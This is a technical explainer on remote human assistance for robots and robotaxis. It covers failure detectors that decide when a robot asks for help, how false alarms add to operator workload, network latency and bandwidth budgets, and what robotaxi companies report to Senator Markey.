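This average can be worse than either command. If the operator steers the hand to the left of a vase and the software steers it to the right, the average can send it into the vase. The software can also infer the wrong target. Some methods weight the possible targets by distance, so a hand that passes a mug on its way to a glass may drift towards the mug. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) presents an alternative in which the operator moves the robot's gripper with a game controller and the software adjusts its share of control from the beginning of the task, including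 when the operator changes their mind.

Other designs give the person and the robot different kinds of work. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) cites a humanoid whose software places its points of contact and keeps it stable while a person operates it, which is the sort of help NEO needed at the dishwasher. Designers can also leave grip force to the robot. Road to VR suspects that NEO's operators work from sight alone, which it compares to pouring wine with numb hands. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands now have touch sensing and force control. The operator could then choose where to hold a glass while the hand controls how hard it squeezes, without touch data being sent over the link.

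The best quantitative results come from *SUBTA* (Liu, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps a person assemble parts with two remote robot arms. It estimates what the operator is trying to do, keeps a plan of the task and assists the movement accordingly. In a study with 12 people, average position accuracy was 1.18 standard deviations better than with ordinary teleoperation, orientation accuracy was 1.75 better, and mental demand was 1.34 lower.

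These are large improvements, even allowing for the small group. But an assembly job has a known set of parts that fit together in known ways, which limits what the operator could be trying to do and makes intent much easier to guess than in a cluttered kitchen.

When an operator takes over after a failure, the software that assists them may be the same software that just failed. If the robot dropped a glass because it misjudged where the rim was, its assistance may pull the operator's hand towards the same wrong place. The operator therefore needs a way to turn the assistance off, as well as the skill and a good enough link to control the robot directly.

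### Whether the robot can reject bad advice

The companies told Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and May Mobility's can also adjust or delay a suggestion. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with actual conditions, even if the operator was looking at an outdated picture. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

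This is plausible for errors that the sensors can detect, because checking a path is often easier than finding one. A car that can't work out how to get around a roadworks site can still check whether the operator's route hits a cone, needs too tight a turn or crosses the path of an approaching van. A robot arm can make similar checks for reach and collisions.

However, robots also ask about things they can't work out from their sensors, such as whether a police officer is waving them through or a road is closed. A robot that could reliably check the answer would have little reason to ask. The Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus had relied on an operator's answer to such a question.

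False obstacles are harder still. Consider again a car that has stopped for what may be a shadow. Let $p$ be the probability, on the car's own evidence, that the obstacle is real, and let $e$ be the chance that the operator's answer is wrong. If the operator says that the road is clear, the remaining probability of a real obstacle is

$$P(\text{obstacle}\mid\text{"clear"})=\frac{pe}{pe+(1-p)(1-e)}$$

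Suppose an operator who is wrong 2 per cent of the time says the path is clear. If the car had put the probability of an obstacle at 99 per cent, that probability is still 67 per cent after the operator's answer, and the car should not move. If the car had put it at 50 per cent, it falls to 2 per cent, the same as the operator's error rate. The check therefore protects against bad advice only when the car already has strong evidence of an obstacle.

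The formula also assumes that the operator and the robot make mistakes independently. But they often use the same cameras, so a scene that confuses one may confuse the other. In the Coco crash in Chicago, for example, the robot's sensors had trouble with the glass too.

Direct control weakens the check further if the software carries out the operator's movements without evaluating them. Tesla says that remote actions stay within a "safety envelope", which requires, for example, a stationary start, limits on speed and acceleration, a good connection and a healthy vehicle. None of these examples is a check for obstacles in the car's path.

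Outside evidence on how well the checks work is scarce. Waymo says it validates in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. It also commissioned a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined training, daily practice and whether the work counted as remote assistance. Neither account includes a figure for how often a car catches a wrong answer.

When a robot can't check an answer, it can still act in a way that limits the harm if the answer is wrong. A car can creep towards the supposed shadow and look again from closer up. If an operator tells a home robot that a carton of milk has gone off, the robot can leave it by the sink for the owner to check instead of pouring it away.

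## Getting the robot to notice trouble and ask for help

An operator who is not watching learns of a failure only if the robot or a bystander reports it, so a remote takeover is vulnerable at its first step, the request for help.

Some faults are easy for the robot to report. A motor controller can detect a jammed joint, and a route planner can report that it found no route. Failures under learned control are harder to report because a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion, produces a next movement in any situation, even after the task has failed. In simulated tests in *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting such failures, two VLAs missed the object they were reaching for and carried on with the placing movement. Separate failure-detection software therefore has to pick up the signs of trouble and send the help request.

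### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for calculating when a robot should ask. It deals with unclear instructions. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

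These probabilities are often wrong, so KnowNo corrects for them with conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that turns a confidence score into a rule with a known error rate:

1. Collect $N$ example situations and have a person mark the correct option in each. This is the calibration set.
2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
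3. Choose a tolerable error rate $\epsilon$. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

The result is a bound:

$$P(\text{the correct option is kept}) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

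Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. With an error rate of 15 per cent, the threshold is the 341st score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 30 per cent. It asks if the model gives the plastic bowl 50 per cent and the metal bowl 35, and acts if the split is 80 to 10. (These probabilities are invented.)

The bound holds because a new situation from the same source as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of being among the lowest 341 is therefore 341/401, or 85 per cent. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter threshold in case the calibration set is unrepresentative.

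The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but the robot asks for help more often with a worse model. In a kitchen task with the same 85 per cent target, the robot needed help in 67 per cent of cases with one language model and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5.

Asking for help greatly improved results, but the robot had to ask very often. When a robot arm sorted toy food in several steps, with a target success rate of 75 per cent, it completed 74 per cent of the tasks with KnowNo and 38 per cent without help. With KnowNo, it asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of the trials.

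The bound also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen task, the plan was right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. KnowNo can establish which bowl the user meant, but the robot needs a detector that works during the movement to notice that the bowl is slipping.

### Signs of trouble during a movement

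A VLA typically plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first part and plans again. Because many VLAs generate these plans partly at random, software can draw several from the same camera image and compare them. If they scatter, the model is probably uncertain how to proceed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that measures the plans' entropy, which stays low when they form a few tight groups. Average spread would be misleading because it can be high even when all the plans are good, for example when some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

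An older detector, STAC, is slow because it draws 256 plans at a time and compares each batch with the last. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* and found that it took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own detector took about 0.04 seconds. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea with less computation, using only one plan at a time. They compare the part of the last plan that the robot has not yet carried out with the start of the new one. They also check for unusual activity inside the model, and the two checks together add only 1 to 2 per cent to the computing time.

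Unfamiliar input is another warning sign. One way to detect it is to compare the outputs of two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to match the first's output on data from successful runs. Their outputs differ when a scene is unlike that data.

Xu and colleagues tested this and several other scores that need no examples of failure. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. These figures somewhat overstate what a company could expect, because it has to choose a score before it knows which will do best.

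Unfamiliar input can be harmless, as when the robot sees a new tablecloth. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only if, over the last few steps, the input has been unfamiliar and the robot's plans have varied widely.

Other detectors use the VLA's internal activity. *SAFE* trains a small classifier on this activity from both successful and failed runs. It tested the classifier on 13 tasks with a real robot arm, measuring the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing). The classifier reached 0.87 on tasks it had trained on but only 0.64 on new ones. This is a serious weakness in a generalist robot, because its owner will keep giving it new tasks.

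Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, need only successful runs. They fit a linear formula that estimates from the VLA's activity what fraction of the task remains, $\hat\zeta$. If a successful run takes $\mu$ seconds on average, the score after $t$ seconds is

$$s=\hat\zeta-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If the robot freezes, its estimated progress stays the same while the elapsed time keeps increasing. In a task that normally takes 30 seconds, with an alarm threshold of 0.2, a robot that was on schedule triggers the alarm 6 seconds after it freezes. It would also trigger the alarm if it waited 6 seconds for a child to pass.

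On new tasks with a real arm, this method averaged 0.81, against 0.60 for the better of the two *SAFE* versions. Here the measure compared individual moments instead of whole runs. On one task, pouring coffee beans, the method scored 0.84 in one test and 0.26 in another, which is far worse than guessing. With only 20 runs per task, the figures for single tasks are uncertain.

Vision-language models can judge a robot's progress from camera images, which gives them a better chance of noticing that it has neatly put away the wrong mug. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their own detector can miss such confident failures, including a robot ignoring its instruction, and that it shouldn't be the only safeguard around people. Robometer, a vision-language model that judges progress, takes about half a second per check, which is acceptable before calling a remote human but too slow for a reflex.

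The detectors described so far assess what has already happened. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts how the scene will look after the next planned movement and estimates the risk of failure before the robot moves. On a real robot, the system's balanced accuracy was 71 per cent for folding cloth, 80 per cent for picking up cubes and 90 per cent for stacking plates. The prediction adds about 14 milliseconds. Training the network requires failed runs as well as successful ones, and failed runs are expensive to collect if they break objects such as plates.

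The simplest detector is a timeout. If a task takes twice as long as usual, the robot asks for help. A timeout needs no training and catches a frozen robot, but it reacts late and misses any task the robot finishes on time but gets wrong.

Timeouts are also a useful baseline for judging more sophisticated detectors. In one common simulator, successful runs end early and failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would look perfect. *SAFE* prevents this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length. Römer and colleagues found that detectors which add up their scores over a whole run recognise failures mainly because failed runs last longer. In simulated tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC usually raised the alarm after an average successful run would have ended. A company should ask any supplier of a detector how much better it performs than a simple timeout.

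### When the error bound fails

Many of these detectors also use conformal prediction to set their alarm threshold. In the simplest version, engineers collect successful runs, take the highest score from each and rank those scores as before. The chance that a new successful run triggers a false alarm is then no higher than the level they chose. Römer and colleagues point out that this bound doesn't cover missed failures, because the calibration set contains no failures.

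A small calibration set also limits how low a false-alarm rate the bound can guarantee. Römer and colleagues had 10 successful runs for each real-world task, so a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The simple ranking rule therefore can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9 per cent. Guaranteeing 5 per cent takes at least 19 runs, and 1 per cent takes at least 99.

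Collecting more runs does not help if the robot then works somewhere different. The proof assumes that the new run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If a dim kitchen raises all the scores, new runs will cluster near the top and false alarms will exceed the bound.

Xu and colleagues saw this on real robots. In a towel-folding task, they started with the towel crumpled and an unfamiliar blue spatula nearby. In a spill-wiping task, they gave a green towel to a robot that had learned with white and grey ones. Most methods did worse in these new conditions when they used thresholds set in familiar ones, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Some of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis. Recalibrating in the new conditions might fix this, but for a home robot it would mean collecting successful runs in every home. *SAFE* had a similar problem when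 calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, with false alarms exceeding the promised rate in three of five test settings.

A change can also lower the scores, so that the detector misses more failures while its false-alarm rate looks excellent. The calibration doesn't reveal this problem. An update to the VLA could cause it by changing the internal activity that some detectors use. Engineers should therefore recalibrate after every update and also test the detector on deliberate failures.

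### What false alarms do to the example fleet

The example fleet attempts 10,000 tasks an hour, of which 100 fail and 9,900 succeed. Suppose its detector catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful tasks:

$$0.90\times100=90 \text{ true requests}, \qquad 0.05\times9{,}900=495 \text{ false requests}$$

Operators receive 585 requests an hour, but only 15 per cent are genuine, and 10 failures still go unreported. At 3 minutes each, the requests take 29 hours of operator time each hour, compared with 5 hours if the robots reported every failure and nothing else.

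Most requests are false because the robot succeeds far more often than it fails. For half the requests to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 per cent. Making the robot more reliable increases the share of false requests. If only 1 task in 1,000 failed, the same detector would send 9 genuine requests and about 500 false ones.

The 5 per cent also has to be a rate per task. If checks were independent, a detector that checks 100 times during a task and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks would interrupt nearly 10 per cent of successful tasks.

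Current detectors perform worse than these assumed figures. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the best detector caught 77 per cent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. For the example fleet, the table uses the rates that Römer and colleagues measured for different settings of FIPER. They changed objects and positions to provoke failures, so a fleet doing familiar work might get fewer false alarms.

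| When FIPER raises an alarm | Failures caught per hour | Failures missed per hour | False requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs present, fixed threshold | 59 | 41 | 1,287 |
| Both signs present, cautious threshold that varies over the run | 72 | 28 | 1,584 |
| Both signs present, sensitive threshold that varies over the run | 91 | 9 | 3,465 |
| Either sign present, fixed threshold | 93 | 7 | 5,643 |
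| Either sign present, sensitive threshold that varies over the run | 100 | 0 | 9,405 |

The last setting catches every failure by flagging almost every task, which amounts to having no detector. Going from the second row to the third catches 19 more failures and adds 1,881 false requests, or 99 for each extra failure caught. At 3 minutes per request, that is about 5 hours of operator time for each extra failure. That time may be worth spending to keep hot oil away from a child, but not to pick up a sock. Going from the third row to the fourth adds 1,089 false requests for each extra failure caught.

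### How early the alarm comes

Catching a failure is of little use if the alarm comes after the damage. The time left for everyone else in the chain is

$$T_{\text{warning}}=T_{\text{harm}}-t_{\text{notice}}$$

and all the remaining steps have to fit into it. For the slipping plate that falls after 3 seconds, a detector that needs 1 second to notice leaves 2. A detector that predicts the failure before it starts makes $t_{\text{notice}}$ negative and adds to the warning.

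Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many simulated failures each detector had caught by different points in a run, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Two of the detectors have versions with and without extra training or memory.

| Detector | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, with memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| *SAFE*, without this memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
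| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| Robometer, further trained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |
| Robometer, as supplied | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |

The version of *SAFE* that catches the most failures by the end catches only 8 per cent of failures by halfway. The version with memory gives far more early warnings, but a company that chose a detector by its final score would not pick it.

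Still, how far into a run the alarm comes doesn't show whether there was time to act. A failure may begin near the end, so even an alarm three quarters of the way through can be early. *SAFE* more usefully compares the alarm with the moment when a person watching the failed run would have taken over. The detector often raised the alarm before that. In one simulated benchmark, it flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult starting scene rather than a mistake. An alarm that early could be valuable because an operator could look at the scene before the robot picks anything up.

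Other alarms come too late to prevent the damage, so an operator can only arrange to clear up afterwards. In examples from Xu and colleagues, the score jumped as a part slipped out of the gripper or a hammer fell between two arms. ReAP looks ahead, but only to the end of the next planned movement, so it is more useful for stopping the robot automatically than for calling a person.

The alarm should therefore trigger the robot's own safe first action, such as putting the object down, before it triggers the help request.

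### Whether to ask often

The main argument for asking often is that a false alarm takes some operator time, while a missed failure may get no human attention. Römer and colleagues suggest the more sensitive setting, in which either sign is enough to call for help, when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items. KnowNo also shows how much a weak robot can gain from frequent questions.

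The argument against is that false requests make robots with real problems wait longer, increase the staff needed, and may lead operators who see mostly false alarms to dismiss real ones. In homes they also invade privacy, since each of the 495 false requests an hour in the first calculation would show a stranger the inside of someone's home for no reason. A robot that asks for help in 92 per cent of trials, as the food-sorting arm did, also saves its owner little work if the owner has to answer.

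The threshold for asking for help should depend on the task. A robot carrying hot soup should ask at the first sign of trouble, while one folding towels can try again before asking. The robot must recognise which situation it is in, but even a simple list of hazardous objects and places would help.

A second automatic check can also reduce the load. Suppose the robot pauses at each of the 585 alarms while a vision-language model examines the scene, and that this model passes on 90 per cent of the true alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones. Operators would then receive about 81 true requests and 50 false ones, at the price of 9 more missed failures. (The rates are invented, and the gain would be smaller if both checks misread the same images.)

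The request should also show the operator what to look for. KnowNo sends the options it could not choose between, so the operator can often answer by picking one. A motion detector produces only a number, which doesn't identify what went wrong. Its request should include the instruction the robot was given and a short clip from before the alarm, so the operator can see how the trouble began.

None of this helps with failures that trigger no alarm. In the first calculation, there are 10 such failures among the 9,415 tasks in which the robot did not ask for help. If staff checked 100 of those tasks at random every hour, they would find about one missed failure every nine hours. Such checks can show over time how many failures the detector misses, but they will rarely lead to a rescue. To get help to robots that fail this way, people nearby need an obvious way to report a problem, such as a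 call button on the robot's body and a phone number that someone answers.

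## Budgeting for delay and bandwidth

Once an operator accepts a help request, the robot's pictures must reach the operator and the operator's commands must travel back. Latency is the delay between an event at one end of the link and its appearance or effect at the other, and it can be given one-way or round-trip. It adds to the picture and execution terms in the sum for time to help. It matters much more under direct control, because it delays every correction the operator makes.

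### Where the time goes

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured these delays in a research car on commercial 4G and 5G networks in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's. When the car's wheel began to turn, a lamp lit up in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the operator's screen detected when the lamp appeared there. The table gives the 5G averages and adds a quarter of a second for a prepared operator to react.

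| Stage | Average delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the scene | 120 |
| Car's computer prepares and encodes the video | 39 |
| Network carries the video to the operator | 15 |
| Operator's computer decodes the video | 10.5 |
| Screen shows the picture | 8 |
| Operator reacts (assumed) | 250 |
| Operator's wheel and both computers process the command | 25 |
| Network carries the command to the car | 10 |
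| Car's steering responds | 270 |
| Total | About 750 |

The network accounts for only 25 of the 500 milliseconds that don't depend on the operator. Switching from 4G to 5G cut the median from 516 to 498 milliseconds, so a developer who wants a lower average should look at the camera and the steering first. However, Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting the other stages from the measured totals. The car was also parked, which may have slowed the steering because tyres are harder to turn at a standstill.

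The distance a machine covers during the delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. The arm speed used below, 0.44 metres per second, comes from the earlier force calculation.

| Machine | 100 ms | 250 ms | 750 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at 0.44 metres per second | 4 cm | 11 cm | 33 cm |
| Humanoid walking at 1.4 metres per second | 14 cm | 35 cm | 1.05 m |
| Car at 10 mph | 0.45 m | 1.1 m | 3.4 m |
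| Car at 30 km/h | 0.8 m | 2.1 m | 6.3 m |

Braking adds to this distance. A robot can also measure the current delay and lower its speed limit to match. If it may travel at most half a metre before a command takes effect, a delay of 750 milliseconds limits it to 0.67 metres per second.

Researchers don't agree on how much delay is acceptable. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured 202 milliseconds from camera to screen and judged this safe only below 20 km/h. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) measured 150 to 160 milliseconds, added 18 to 20 for a 5G network, and called the result optimal for remote driving. The two delays differ by only about 25 milliseconds, which can hardly explain such different conclusions.

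### The slow cases

The network adds little to the average delay, but it can cause very long delays. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) compared two 5G operators and two satellite services, Starlink and OneWeb, from moving vehicles in and around Copenhagen. The researchers sent a data packet every 2 milliseconds in each direction. The table shows one-way delays from vehicle to server, the direction video travels.

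| Connection | City, median | City, slowest 1% take at least | City, over 500 ms or lost | Forest, over 500 ms or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G operator A | 17 ms | 137 ms | Under 0.01% | 4% |
| 5G operator B | 22 ms | 131 ms | Under 0.01% | 27% |
| Starlink | 43 ms | Over 500 ms or lost | 15% | 49% |
| OneWeb | 89 ms | Over 500 ms or lost | 22% | 61% |

On operator A in the city, 1 packet in 10,000 took 476 milliseconds or more, which at this sending rate is one every 20 seconds.

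The satellite services did badly because buildings and trees blocked the view of the sky. A fixed dish on a roof should do better, but *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) reports latency spikes on Starlink every 15 seconds, when the connection is handed over. An operator guiding a robot's hand for three minutes would experience about 12 spikes. Satellite figures also go out of date quickly. *A Large-Scale IPv6-Based Measurement of the Starlink Network* (2024) found that by July 2025 Starlink's average latency had fallen substantially in every region it probed.

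Video frames take longer to arrive than single packets, because a frame is complete only when its last packet arrives. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) streamed recorded sensor data from a car driving around Minneapolis. With a single camera and no added compression, 29 per cent of frames took longer than 100 milliseconds, the industry group 5GAA's target for video sent to the operator. Commands sent to the car took a median of 17 milliseconds, but 36 per cent missed the 20-millisecond target.

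A late frame also delays the frames queued behind it in the car's transmitter. When the car switched from one mast to another, the average network delay per frame rose from 48 to 89 milliseconds. In one bad stretch it rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. If a new frame is late, the screen may repeat the old one, so the operator needs to see how old the picture is.

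For a home robot, the household's own network may be the weak point. In a laboratory, Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, measured a one-way video delay over Wi-Fi of 62 milliseconds at the median and 86 at the 95th percentile. Conditions in homes are less controlled. *BLADE* (2026) attributes long delays in real-time streaming to devices competing for the Wi-Fi channel. *A Remote WiFi Performance Tool* (2026) cites measurements from thousands of homes, where the line to the internet provider often accounted for most of the delay and oversized buffers added more under load. For example, if 250 kilobytes of photos are queued ahead of the robot's video on a 10 Mbps (megabits per second) uplink, the video is delayed by 0.2 seconds.

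### What the robotaxi companies report

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. It published these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
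| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

These figures are hard to compare. Waymo's letter to the senator gives median delays for transmission alone. It isn't clear whether every company counted video encoding and decoding. Only two worst-case delays are public, and May Mobility's is about four times its typical delay.

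Senator Markey's office and Waymo also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues that the network route matters much more than physical distance, since its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office points to the extra 100 milliseconds for Waymo's operators abroad, who work in the Philippines. Both are partly right. Light in optical fibre takes about 8 milliseconds to travel 1,000 miles, which would hardly show in the figures, but at least 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila. Distance alone therefore accounts for at least half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

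Tesla's lack of figures is the most serious gap, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets its operators drive. Aurora also gave no figures, but its operators only advise.

### What delay does to control

Suppose an operator is steering a robot along a line and corrects in proportion to the error on the screen. If a correction takes effect $\tau$ seconds after the error it responds to, the robot's distance from the line, $x$, follows

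$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k\,x(t-\tau)$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the operator corrects. If $k\tau$ is below $1/e$, or 0.37, the robot returns smoothly to the line. Above that it overshoots, because the operator is still correcting an error that has already gone. Above $\pi/2$, or 1.57, each swing is larger than the last and control fails.

With $k=2$ per second, overshooting starts at a delay of 0.18 seconds and control fails at 0.79. The 0.75 seconds in the Luxembourg budget would be very close to failure. With gentler corrections, at $k=0.5$, the limits rise to 0.74 and 3.1 seconds. This is why slowing down helps. (Real operators also anticipate, which the model ignores, while real cars are harder to steer than this.)

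When the delay gets too long for continuous steering, operators often switch to a move-and-wait strategy, which researchers have known from remote manipulators since the 1960s. They make a small movement, wait for the picture to catch up and then move again. If a task takes $T_0$ seconds without delay and needs $N$ separate movements, then roughly

$$T=T_0+N(t_{\text{round trip}}+t_{\text{react}})$$

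If an operator picks up a mug in 10 movements and pauses after each one for a half-second round trip and a quarter-second reaction, the pauses add 7.5 seconds. With a two-second round trip, they add 22.5 seconds. That is tolerable if the mug stays where it is, but the strategy fails when the scene changes during a pause, for example if a plate is slipping or a car is in moving traffic.

Delay also matters when a robot hand presses on a stiff object, because the force keeps rising until the command to stop arrives. If the hand moves at 2 centimetres per second and the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, a half-second delay adds 100 newtons, which is probably too much for a wine glass. Driving experiments can't establish a safe delay for this kind of work, and the robot has to limit the force itself.

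The most widely cited limit for remote driving is 300 milliseconds, from Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*. They tested 28 people in a driving simulator under several scenarios. A latency of about 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen their driving, and their confidence in remote driving fell during the study. Variable latency did not consistently worsen their driving. Senator Markey's office cites the study for its statement that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but that goes further than the evidence, which shows worse driving in a simulator. The study also does not establish that shorter delays are safe.

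Other limits are based on similarly loose evidence. Provost and colleagues cite a finding that performance starts to suffer at 100 milliseconds of delay and becomes unacceptable after 500, but it comes from a 2002 paper on multiplayer games. They also cite a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds from a 2007 review of remotely operated robots.

Khalil and Kwon's newer experiment shows more clearly how control breaks down. They ran a simulated car 180 times at 30 km/h on straight and curved roads, with a program steering it along the lane using delayed video. The table shows the measured one-way delays, their sum and the share of 30 runs that the car completed.

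| Video delay | Command delay | Sum | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | About 9 ms | 71 ms | 100% |
| 136 ms | About 9 ms | 145 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | About 9 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | About 9 ms | 296 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 294 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 395 ms | 10% |

The largest drop in Khalil and Kwon's figures comes between 75 and 150 milliseconds of added video delay (136 and 211 as measured), earlier than the 150 to 225 where they place the collapse. The two conditions whose delays added up to about 295 milliseconds had similar results, 11 and 9 completed runs, although the delay was split differently. A company should therefore judge direct control by the delay of the whole loop, since a low one-way delay doesn't rule out a slow return path or slow steering.

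The program kept the same target speed and didn't anticipate, so these aren't limits for human drivers. Evidence from real streets is less precise about delay. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving in Las Vegas and named latency and the limited sense of touch as problems. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience had safety-related events most often, including late braking for traffic signs. Lack of practice may therefore cause some of the apparent effects of delay.

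### Why remote assistance has no agreed limit

No research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. One reason is that the robot's software keeps steering and braking while it waits, so delay doesn't cause the growing swings that occur when an operator controls the robot directly. The operator also takes much longer to think than the signal takes to travel. In its letter, Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". If that were five seconds, an extra 200 milliseconds for a round trip abroad would add 4 per cent.

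A single limit would also make little sense, because answers go out of date at different rates. A closed road will probably still be closed in a minute, but a gap in traffic may have gone. Zoox says its robotaxis would reject stale guidance, but this covers only changes the car can detect. The senator's office asks whether the operator in the school bus case had an outdated picture, but gives no evidence of this.

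Giving each answer an expiry time, counted from when the camera took the picture, would be more useful. May Mobility's letter describes controls that stop its vehicles from carrying out expired commands, but it doesn't specify when a command expires.

### How much data a robot has to send

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, limits how much of the scene the operator sees. Take a robot with three cameras at 8 Mbps each, the figure that Fezeu and colleagues use for a car camera. Its depth sensor produces 640 by 480 measurements of 16 bits, 30 times a second. That is 147 Mbps, which we can assume compression reduces to 8. For touch, it sends 44 force readings of 2 bytes each and a 40-byte header, 1,000 times a second:

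$$3\times8+8+\frac{(44\times2+40)\times8\times1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx33\text{ Mbps}$$

In Minneapolis, average uplink speeds were 47 Mbps on AT&T, 72 on Verizon and 78 on T-Mobile. Downlinks were several times faster because these networks mainly serve people who download. One such robot would fit on any of the three networks. Two would need 66 Mbps, too much for AT&T, and three would need 99, too much for all of them. The tests used one device in a moving car, so a cell's total capacity may be higher, but the robots would share it with everyone's phones. When Fezeu and colleagues had two vehicles stream at once, each got roughly half the radio resources and the median delay more than doubled.

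A home connection may not be enough even for one. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) measured median uplink speeds at four sites in Finland, the lowest about 20 Mbps.

The example fleet makes 100 requests an hour, and each takes 3 minutes to handle, so an average of 5 sessions are open at once. Together they need 165 Mbps, which a mobile network can easily carry if the robots are spread across a city, but probably not if they are all in one cell. With the imperfect detector from the previous section, the fleet makes 585 requests an hour, which keeps an average of 29 sessions open and requires almost 1,000 Mbps. Watching all 1,000 robots continuously would require 33,000 Mbps.

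Remote assistance can work with much less bandwidth. If 20 robots in one cell each send a 2-megabyte clip over a shared 47 Mbps uplink, all the clips arrive in about 7 seconds. Live sessions for the same 20 robots would need 660 Mbps.

### What the remedies cost the operator

A predictive display draws the robot where it should be by now, based on the commands already sent. This can reduce overcorrection, because the operator sees the effect of a movement at once. But the software can't reliably predict how people near the robot will move. If the picture is half a second old, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second is 0.7 metres from where the operator sees them. The prediction can also be wrong about the robot, for example if its hand has caught on a drawer while the display shows it moving freely. The operator needs to see which parts of the picture are predicted.

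Selective video quality keeps the important part of the scene sharp and compresses the rest. Compression helps reduce delay. In the single-camera test in Minneapolis, a modern video format cut the share of frames delayed by more than 100 milliseconds from 29 to 0.5 per cent. But compression removes detail, which may include the edge of a glass door or a child's hand at the side of the picture. Choosing what to keep sharp also requires locating the trouble, which a robot that has just failed may be unable to do.

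Automatic video quality control can react too late. Fezeu and colleagues found that WebRTC, a common system for live video, took about 10 seconds to respond to a sudden drop in network speed. Laser scanner data is even harder to stream. Even after the team thinned out the data, a scan took a median of 2 seconds to arrive, and further thinning made automatic object detection worse.

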